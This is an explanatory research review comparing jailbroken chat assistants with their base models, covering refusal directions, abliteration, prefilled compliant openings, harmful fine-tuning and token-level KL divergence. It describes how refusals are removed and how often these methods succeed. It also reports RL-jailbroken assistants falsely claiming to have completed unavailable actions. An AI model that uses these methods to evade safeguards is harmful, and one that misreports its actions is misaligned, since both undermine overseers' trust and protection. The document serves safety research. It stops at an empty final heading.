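# Do Jailbroken Assistants Behave Like Their Base Models or Like Something New?

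## What is being compared, and the four possible answers

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model trained in two stages. Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training then trains that model to answer questions in a steady, helpful voice and decline requests its developer considers harmful. A jailbreak is anything that makes the assistant comply with requests its training taught it to refuse.

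Many papers study how jailbreaks work and how often they succeed, but it is less settled what kind of model is answering after a jailbreak succeeds. The assistant may have reverted to the text-continuing base model it was trained from, or it may be the same assistant without its refusals. It may also be playing a different character, or it may have picked up habits and faults that it had at no earlier stage.

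### From base model to assistant

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of books, articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reserves the term "base model" for a model that has had this training and no other. Such a model learns a great deal, because predicting the next line of a worked multiplication, for example, takes some grasp of multiplication. But it has no settled habit of answering anyone. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B,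 a post-trained model of the same size, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped.

Post-training is all training after pretraining, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example conversations. It usually counts only errors in the response, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. Preference tuning trains on whole responses. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, instead rewards correct results on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check them. Developers use the same methods to train refusal, either by including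 refusals of harmful requests in the example conversations or by rewarding them.

All of this training uses a chat template, a fixed format with special tokens that mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. The template finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. In a small exercise in Lambert's book, a one-billion-parameter base model given a fixed set of prompts rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, it gives short answers to the same prompts and ends them properly.

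The line between base models and post-trained models is not entirely sharp. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant if its prompt contains enough example dialogue; one early project used fourteen sample conversations. In their account, the post-trained model is still predicting text, specifically the lines of a character called the Assistant. Post-training makes that character the default and fills in its traits.

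### Two ways to jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. The attacker in the paper can only type into a chat window. This is a prompt-level jailbreak, which changes the input but not the model's weights. Techniques that write the first few words of the assistant's reply are also prompt-level, since they leave the weights unchanged.

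Weight-level jailbreaks change the model itself, which usually requires a copy of the weights or access to a fine-tuning service. An attacker can fine-tune the assistant on examples of harmful compliance, use reinforcement learning to reward it, or edit the weights directly to suppress refusal. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared these three methods on two assistants and found that all of them brought harmful compliance close to the maximum score, but the resulting models differed in other ways.

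Most measurements of jailbreaks cannot detect differences of that sort, because they record only whether the model stopped refusing, not how it behaves once it has. Wei and colleagues, for example, sorted outcomes by whether the model refused, gave an on-topic answer, or did something unclear. They deliberately did not score the quality of the answers, remarking only that jailbroken responses often looked informative and accurate.

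### Where the question came from

Two ideas from 2023 shaped the discussion. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the first, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* that May. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google's Bard's in 58%. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

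If a thousand examples are enough to add assistant behavior to a base model, a fairly small intervention such as a jailbreak might remove it, leaving the base model's behavior.

The hypothesis has not held up well as a general account of post-training. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning kept rising along a power law as they added fine-tuning examples, and that suitably post-trained models could use knowledge that they had not gained in pretraining. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Lambert says outright that it is wrong, and increasingly so as reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computation used to train leading models.

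The superficial alignment hypothesis survives in a more careful form. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both sides had been using "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining them. They replace these terms with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to strong performance. But getting the best performance from a base model could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. This suggests a test for jailbreaks. If a jailbreak undid post-training, the skills would presumably still be in the weights, but they should again become hard to reach.

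Refusal may be more superficial than the rest of what post-training teaches. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) added to base models only the part of alignment it classes as superficial. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the models still fell short of the aligned models on grade-school mathematics and a test of truthfulness, and their output probabilities never fully matched. So the hypothesis could be wrong about the assistant as a whole and still be roughly right about its refusals.

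The other idea is Wei and colleagues' explanation of why safety training fails, which describes two failure modes. Under competing objectives, a prompt brings the model's safety training into conflict with its training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, and the model complies despite the safety training. Under mismatched generalization, the input takes a form that pretraining covered but safety training did not, so the model can respond to it but hasn't learned to refuse. Attacks built on these principles succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested against the leading models of the day.

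Wei and colleagues explained why refusals fail and did not ask what sort of model answers afterward, but their explanation contains hints of more than one answer. They attribute failures from competing objectives partly to pretraining, which discourages unlikely text such as a sudden refusal after a compliant opening. That tendency comes from the base model. These failures also occur because the assistant obeys an instruction that happens to rule out refusing, and post-training is what teaches it to obey instructions. In mismatched generalization, the assistant still follows instructions when the input is strange and only its safety training fails to carry over, so it is close to an assistant without refusals.

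### Activations and the refusal direction

Researchers often can't distinguish these cases from behavior alone, so they also examine the model's internals and its next-token probabilities.

As a model processes text, it holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer uses the vector and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The values at a given layer are the model's activations there. A direction in activation space is a vector of the same length, and one can measure how far an activation points along it. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations over texts that have some property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it.

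Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, just before the reply starts. Subtracting the averages at each layer and position gave a set of candidate vectors, from which they kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts. With $\hat{r}$ standing for that vector scaled to length one, removing it from an activation $x$ is a single operation:

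$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

Removing this vector, known as the refusal direction, from the models' activations at every layer and token mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Permanently editing the weights to remove the direction has an identical effect to removing it from the activations, and is called abliteration.

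*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for refusals based on a missing capability or an unclear request. But steering along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. A cautious conclusion is that the refusal direction largely determines whether many chat models refuse.

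There is also evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate operations. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Under some successful jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it.

### Comparing output probabilities

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The standard measure of how far one such distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

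$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum is over all tokens $v$. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

An example with invented numbers shows how it behaves. Take a harmful request, and group the possible first tokens into those that begin a refusal and those that do not. The assistant puts 0.98 on refusing and the base model 0.30. With the assistant as $P$ and the base model as $Q$, the divergence is

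$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.30}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.70}\approx 1.09 \text{ nats}.$$

Now suppose a compliant answer is already under way. The assistant puts 0.02 on breaking off to refuse at the next token, and the base model 0.01:

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx 0.004 \text{ nats}.$$

The gap has shrunk by a factor of nearly 300. (Sorting tokens into two groups cannot raise the figure, so the full-vocabulary divergence would be at least this large in both cases.) The order of the two models also matters. With the base model as $P$, the first-token figure is about 2.13 nats. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) puts the aligned model first, as here, and in its measurements on real models the difference is likewise concentrated in the first few tokens.

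The example also shows that the comparison is informative only where the assistant and the base model differ. Once they agree to within 0.004 nats, a jailbroken model that matches one will also match the other, so its closeness to the base model is no evidence that it has turned into the base model.

### The four hypotheses

Stated exactly, the possible answers are these:

- Return to base: the jailbroken assistant behaves as its base model would.
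- Assistant minus refusal: the jailbreak removes refusal and leaves the rest of the assistant in place.
- Another persona: the jailbreak moves the model from the assistant character to a different one.
- New traits or damage: the jailbreak produces behavior found in neither the base model nor the assistant.

Return to base is often assumed in passing. For example, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks from activations, says abliterated models "behave more like base models but may retain subtle differences". The main support for assistant minus refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who reported that removing the refusal direction had little effect on other capabilities.

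The "another persona" answer is easy to confuse with "return to base". Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. A jailbreak could then bring out a different one. They cite research that found an Assistant Axis, a direction in activation space with the default assistant at one extreme, near helpful and professional human types. Steering a model away from that extreme makes it seem to lose track of being an AI assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. The material for a new persona may therefore come from the base model. The two answers still differ, because a model that has changed persona keeps to the new one, while a base model takes on whichever character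 the text calls for.

Kabir and Tiganj give a clear case of new traits. They used reinforcement learning to train assistants to comply with harmful requests, and the assistants also began claiming to have completed actions that were not available to them.

The table sets out what each hypothesis leads one to expect.

| Hypothesis | Behavior | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
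| Return to base | Drifts into continuing text; assistant style and instruction-following fade on harmless requests too | Closer to the base model's than to the assistant's on the same text | Divergence from the base model falls toward zero, including where base model and assistant disagree |
| Assistant minus refusal | Same tone, format and skill, with refusals missing | Like the assistant's except along the refusal direction; may still register harm | Close to the assistant's except where a refusal would start |
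| Another persona | Coherent, but with a different voice, values or self-description across many topics | Shifted along persona directions, away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis | Far from the assistant's wherever the character shows; near the base model's only if its prompt calls for the same character |
| New traits or damage | Errors, false claims or habits that neither parent has | Unlike both parents | Far from both parents |

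Much of the useful evidence comes from harmless requests, because all four hypotheses allow the model to comply with a harmful one. When the same model is asked for a recipe or a proof, only return to base implies that the answer should lose its assistant form in the particular way a base model's would.

The answer may differ between jailbreaks. Some attacks append a string of near-nonsense, found by automated search, to a request. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string makes the model treat the Assistant as a more compliant character. They guess that the model is still playing the Assistant but doing it badly, much as a drunk author might mishandle a character. A role-play prompt, which openly supplies a character, could well work differently. A single jailbreak may also produce a mixture, such as an assistant that stops refusing and loses some of its accuracy.

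### Two traps in the comparison

Many papers call the model they start from "the base model" even when it is a finished assistant. Kabir and Tiganj's "aligned base models" are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both chat models. When they report that the models jailbroken by reinforcement learning had the most "base-like" internal representations, they mean that those models stayed close to the assistant, not that they returned to a pretrained state. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, use the term for pretrained models such as Llama-2-7B.

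The second trap is that a true base model has no chat format, so its behavior depends heavily on how it is prompted. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so it received plain text while the assistant received the chat template. On questions about the model's own nature, the word "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34% for the assistant and under 9% for the base model, but the paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and prompt format.

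A LessWrong post, *base llms refuse too*, describes the same difficulty with refusals. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense inside its own chat template, so the experimenters changed the wrapper. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled the template without trouble. A commenter on the post tested Pythia 12B, an older base model, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt merely labeled the speakers, but all of them when the prompt also began with a sentence describing a helpful, polite assistant. Either figure could be reported as the base model's refusal rate, so whether a jailbroken assistant that complies with most requests appears to have returned to base behavior can depend on the wrapper used for the base model.

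Some behaviors are less sensitive to how the prompt is formatted. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested every base model and assistant with and without the chat wrapper, and found that the wrapper neither created nor removed sycophancy, the tendency to give way to someone else's stated opinion. However, labeling the speakers changed whether one base model deferred most to the user or to a professor.

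Testing each model in both prompt formats helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests the base and aligned models in each pair both with and without the aligned model's chat template. A study of jailbreaks also has to test the jailbroken model in both formats. If it resembles the base model only when the two models receive different formats, the format may account for the resemblance.

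## How base models respond to harmful requests

Researchers can only call a jailbroken assistant base-like if they know how its base model responds to the same request. Measurements since 2024 show that many base models do not simply comply with harmful requests. Many people have assumed that they do, since nobody has trained them to refuse. Arditi and colleagues, for example, described refusal as something that develops exclusively in fine-tuning.

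### How often base models refuse

In September 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published *base llms refuse too*, an early test of the assumption. They gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

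Matching opening phrases is a crude way to detect refusals. It misses refusals in unusual wording, which base models are more likely to produce, and it can count an admission of inability, such as "I cannot, I don't know how", as a refusal. It also doesn't separate harmful answers from rambling among the remaining replies. Kissane and colleagues also read the completions, and warned against putting much weight on the exact rates. They acknowledged that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in the Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B base models.

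Later measurements vary widely. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also identified refusals by matching opening phrases. It found that the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of harmful prompts, while its two post-trained versions refused 98% and 99%. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) used a language model as the judge and found that the OLMo 2 1B base model rarely refused, while all four later checkpoints refused nearly everything.

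*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) scored refusal and harmful compliance separately on 159 prompts from the HarmBench test set. The Llama 3 8B base model explicitly refused 55% of the prompts, and a safety classifier judged 48% of its replies harmful. These figures add up to more than 100% because a reply can open with a refusal and still be judged harmful. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 61% and 33%, so at least 6% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

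| Base model | Harmful requests | Base model refuses | Post-trained version refuses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 100, JailbreakBench | 48% | 90% | *base llms refuse too* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100, AdvBench | 21% | 98–99% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| OLMo 2 1B | 60, AdvBench | Few | Nearly all | Labunets |
| Llama 3 8B | 159, HarmBench | 55% | Not reported | Yu and colleagues |
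| Qwen2.5 7B | 159, HarmBench | 61% | Not reported | Yu and colleagues |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of requests. Yu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 7B base model complied harmfully with 7.5% of the prompts in AdvBench, about a third of those in HarmBench, and 61.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which look like harmless questions. A jailbroken assistant and its base model should therefore be tested on the same requests before their rates are compared.

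These scores don't measure whether a harmful answer would be useful, because the classifier judges whether a reply is harmful, not whether it is correct. According to informal remarks in the 2024 post and its comments, LLaMA 1 7B often seemed "a bit dumb" and sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Pythia 12B often wrote nonsense.

### The effect of prompt format

Most of these figures come from base models whose prompts presented them as assistants. When Kissane and colleagues altered the chat template that Gemma 2 9B base could not handle, they also changed the label on the answering speaker from "model" to "assistant", which may have encouraged refusal. One commenter noted that a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". For LLaMA 1 7B, they removed the sentence describing a helpful, polite assistant that its chat version,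 Vicuna, normally receives. They did not want the base model to pick up the behavior from the prompt, as Pythia 12B did when given that sentence.

Other choices push base models toward assistant behavior. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* uses a template written for each base model to get the best output quality, which probably favors replies that look like an assistant's. Before scoring refusals, Yu and colleagues cut each reply off at the first sign of a new conversational turn and deleted any opening repetition of the prompt. This makes the score cleaner but hides two habits that distinguish a base model from an assistant. They also replaced Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version because the base model did not reliably follow the format. Their results still list it as a base model, but its figures, which the table above omits, don't describe the pretrained model.

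*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* attributes the gibberish that Qwen3-1.7B base produces under the chat template to special tokens the model cannot parse. It suggests that giving the base model a few example exchanges in a matching format would make for a cleaner comparison. But no format is neutral, because example exchanges also push a base model toward acting as an assistant.

A jailbroken assistant normally receives its input inside the chat template. If a jailbreak literally returned a model to its base state, Qwen3-1.7B should produce gibberish with that template, and Gemma 2 9B should mostly repeat the request. A fluent harmful answer from either model is therefore evidence against a literal return to base. This test doesn't work for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, because its base version handles the template well.

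### Do base models and assistants refuse by the same mechanism?

If chat training only strengthens a refusal mechanism already built in pretraining, a refusal direction taken from the assistant should also work in the base model. To test this, Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute one direction from each base model and one from each chat model, then applied both to the base model. Adding either direction at a single layer made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but it also induced refusals of harmless ones. Removing the direction at every layer and token almost eliminated refusal in the Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B base models. They concluded that chat training reinforces an existing refusal mechanism in these two model families.

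LLaMA 1 7B was an exception. Adding a refusal direction still induced refusals, but removing one did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, removal worked with the direction from Vicuna's own activations but failed with the one from the base model. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's included long moral explanations. When steered with its own direction, the base model often claimed that it did not understand the request or could not fulfill it, responses the paper calls "incompetent refusals". Refusal in this model may not depend on a single direction, or the model may be too weak to give clear results.

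Transfer in the opposite direction, from base model to assistant, works less well even in newer models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports these refusal rates on harmful prompts:

| Assistant | No change | Its own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

The paper treats all three as failed transfers, although in Qwen the base model's direction removed most of the refusals. Directions separating true from false statements, by contrast, transferred from the base model to the assistant with almost no loss. The assistant's direction may include something the base model also uses to refuse, while a direction computed from a base model, which refuses only some of the time, may mostly capture the difference between harmful and harmless topics. This would reconcile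 the two sets of experiments, but neither study tests it.

Researchers can study OLMo 3 7B more closely because its developers released checkpoints from throughout training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a cosine of 0.155 between the base model's refusal direction and the assistant's, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. Random directions matched to the spread of the model's activations stayed below 0.070 in 95% of cases, so the base model has a precursor to the assistant's direction, but a weak one. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so further pretraining was not bringing the two directions closer together. In OLMo 2 1B, Labunets similarly found that removing the base model's direction made almost no difference and that a working refusal direction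 was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues make the strongest case that base models have their own refusal mechanism. They searched each model for a small set of neurons, under 1% of the total, that would produce refusals by itself. Switching off these neurons cut refusals on HarmBench from 55% to zero in Llama 3 8B base and from 61% to under 1% in Qwen2.5 7B base. Harmful compliance rose to 91% in Llama and 89% in Qwen.

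Some of that rise comes from the search, which also optimized the rest of the network to produce harmful answers, though on different prompts. In Qwen, switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons also reduced refusals to 23%, which suggests the base model's refusals are fragile as well as localized. Separate searches of one checkpoint found sets that shared only 26% of their components, so the model may have many partly overlapping ways of producing a refusal.

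On this evidence, base models refuse through mechanisms that researchers can disrupt. Of the model families, these base-model mechanisms seem to account for a substantial part of the assistant's refusal in Qwen 1.5 but little of it in OLMo 3.

### Where the refusals come from

A base model predicts likely text, so its refusals must come from something in its training data. An obvious candidate is ChatGPT output. People posted a great deal of it online, including refusals, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained later than that. Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B because its web data predates the release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so leaked ChatGPT text cannot be the only cause, though it could explain why the newer base models' refusals sound so much like a chat model's.

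Commenters on the post questioned whether the newer models were base models in the usual sense. One suspected that the developers had given them some safety fine-tuning before release. Others cited the developers' reports. Qwen2's pretraining data included text generated by Qwen 1.5 models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data", and commenters thought the same might be true of Qwen 1.5, whose data is undocumented. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances".

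Filtering pretraining data could teach a base model to refuse even if no refusals are added to the data. If a filter deletes passages in which someone answers a dangerous question, most of the remaining passages that raise such a question leave it unanswered, and the model learns that declining is the likely continuation. But the commenter who proposed filtering as the main cause could not explain LLaMA 1's refusals this way and later withdrew the argument. The commenter still held only that filtering and ChatGPT text may account for much of the eloquence of modern base models' refusals. Kissane and colleagues added the uncertainty about pretraining data to their limitations, crediting a comment by Lawrence Chan.

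Pythia 12B provides a partial check because its training data, the Pile, is public. Its refusal rate is 13%, well below LLaMA 1's, and a commenter who searched the Pile for the kind of refusal it produced found no examples. Another commenter suggested that the refusals come from people online very often writing that they can't help because they don't know how. That would fit the claims of incompetence from both Pythia and LLaMA 1. Ordinary text probably supplies a modest tendency to refuse, which assistant text and filtering then strengthen. But the models compared in 2024 also differ in size, age and training recipe, so the comparisons cannot separate these causes.

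Some developers now put safety data into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made from web pages that a classifier rated significantly harmful. The researchers rewrote each page as a dialogue in which an assistant acknowledges the request without judging the user and explains why it is inappropriate.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) more directly compares base models, which the researchers trained with and without added passages of safety reflection. Before any supervised fine-tuning, attacks on the JB-Completions test succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for models trained on two versions of the reflection data. The paper also reports that SafeLM, a model whose pretraining included safety training, refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style or design a diaper advertisement.

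Pretraining data can give a base model some of an assistant's caution. If developers widely use such data, whether as a defense or by accident, a jailbreak that returned an assistant to its base model would still leave some of that caution in place.

### Full compliance and return to base

The Llama 3 8B base model gives harmful replies to about 48% of HarmBench requests. Yu and colleagues reached 91% with it only by disabling its refusals. If a jailbreak made the assistant version comply with 90% of the requests, the assistant would be nearly twice as compliant as the unmodified base model. That would fit the assistant-minus-refusal hypothesis, which predicts near-total compliance, better than the return-to-base hypothesis, which predicts a mixture of refusals, claims of incompetence, repeated prompts and harmful answers.

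The argument is weaker for a model such as OLMo 2 1B, whose base version rarely refuses, because a low refusal rate in the jailbroken assistant fits both the hypothesis that it behaves like its base model and the hypothesis that it behaves like something new. A base model that does not refuse may be rambling instead of helping, so researchers would also have to count harmful answers.

A jailbroken assistant that still refuses some requests has not necessarily returned to its base model's behavior, because a jailbreak that only partly works would also leave some refusals. A better test would give both models the same prompt format and check whether the assistant refuses the same requests as its base model, in the same blunt or incompetent way.

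## How far the assistant's word probabilities move from the base model's

Next-token probabilities allow a finer comparison than refusal rates, which reduce a whole answer to a single label. Researchers can run the same text through the base model and the assistant and see at which words their predictions differ. These measurements provide the best evidence that jailbroken assistants return to their base models' behavior. They suggest that safety training changes little beyond the first few words of an answer, so an assistant that gets past those words without refusing may already be predicting text much as its base model would.

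### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues made this comparison in June 2024 with two pairs of models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and the chat version of each. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a test set covering 11 kinds of misuse, and had a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each one. They then gave both models in a pair the instruction $x$ and the answer $y$ up to some point, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token, $k$:

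$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{assistant}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

In this procedure, both models only predict the next word of an answer that neither of them wrote. In both pairs, $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

If an assistant's caution is mostly in its opening words, a base model given those words should become cautious too. On HEx-PHI, the Llama-2 assistant began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma assistant began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with one of five such phrases and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Without a phrase, 68.6% of the Llama-2 base model's answers were harmful. The most effective phrase, "I apologize, but I cannot", reduced that to 2.1%, and the least effective to 16.4%. For the Gemma base model, harmful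 answers fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%, depending on the phrase. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make them start one.

In the extreme case, training could stop a model from giving a harmful answer by changing only the probability of the answer's first token. The probability of the complete answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is still one. The model would then never start the answer itself, but it would complete the answer if something else supplied the first token.

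Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example conversations don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalized for what would follow a compliant opening.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mechanical reason why the change is concentrated in the early tokens. Training on a token to which the model already gives probability $p$ pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. If the base model is nearly certain how a refusal will continue, training on the later words of the refusal barely changes the model. Their formal result assumes near-certainty, but their measured probabilities level off at around 0.5. That leaves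 a considerable push on later tokens, so the mechanism probably explains only part of the concentration. They partly concede this by calling their measurements a "soft" version of the assumption.

A fine-tuning experiment gives causal evidence that the opening of an answer matters. Training the Llama-2 assistant on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions near their original values, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly after that. The rate reached only 4.6%. In Gemma, the same penalty reduced the rate from 81.6% to 1.9%.

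### From similar predictions to "jailbroken equals base"

Qi and colleagues say that alignment leaves an assistant's predictions for later harmful tokens largely unaffected, so after the opening they are similar to the base model's. This finding describes an ordinary assistant reading a harmful answer, and Qi and colleagues do not conclude from it that a jailbroken assistant is its base model. Extending the finding to what a jailbroken assistant would write has several problems.

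One limitation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, itself a chat model, wrote the answers. Its text has an assistant's tone and layout, and after a few dozen tokens both models can predict the next word by following that style. If the models had written their own text, the base model might have produced a forum thread or a list of further questions, while the assistant kept to one organized answer. The measurement can't detect this difference because both models only assign probabilities to answers that are already written.

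Small differences at each token also add up. The divergence between two models' complete answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text that the first model itself writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid x)\,\|\,Q(y\mid x)\big)=\sum_k \mathbb{E}_{y_{<k}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose two models differ by only 0.02 nats per token. Over 300 tokens this adds up to 6 nats, so a typical answer from the first model is about 400 times as probable under that model as under the second. Someone who knew both models' probabilities could easily tell which one wrote it.

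Real differences after the opening can be much larger than that. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, report that the divergence between the Llama 3.1 8B assistant and its base model on harmful requests starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5. If these figures are in nats, the first five tokens contribute at most 9 nats and the next hundred contribute around 50, so most of the total comes after the opening.

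The predictions may also be similar simply because any language model tends to continue an answer that has already begun. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each actual next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few tokens in both refusals and harmful answers. Much of the agreement between assistant and base model could therefore arise because the preceding text leaves few plausible continuations. An assistant that never refused but was otherwise unchanged would agree with the base model in the same places.

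Some of Qi and colleagues' figures also fit poorly with a complete return to base behavior. When the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the Llama-2 assistant went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. The rate rose to 56.1% with 20 tokens, but only to 57.0% with 40. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions without any tokens supplied. So the assistant seems to have kept some tendency to abandon a harmful answer, even 40 tokens in.

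Fine-tuning, by contrast, made the Llama-2 assistant give harmful answers more often than the base model, 87.9% of the time compared with 68.6%, after just six training steps on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also measured this jailbroken model's distance from the original assistant, rather than from the base model, using text that the jailbroken model wrote. The distance was again greatest in the first few tokens. For the rest of the answer, the jailbroken model stayed relatively close to the assistant, as the assistant-minus-refusal hypothesis predicts.

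*SafeCOMM* (2025) comes closer to testing return to base. It measures how far three models, which lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them on telecommunications text, diverge from their unaligned base models on harmful telecom prompts. The divergence is high in the first few tokens and then falls quickly, which the paper describes as convergence toward the unsafe base model. But Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in assistants that nobody had tampered with. A real return to base should show up in the first few tokens, where assistant and base model differ most. The telecom models were still far from the base there. To show movement toward the base model, one would need to measure all three distances between the damaged model, the original assistant and the base model on the same text.

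### What remains of the base model's preferences

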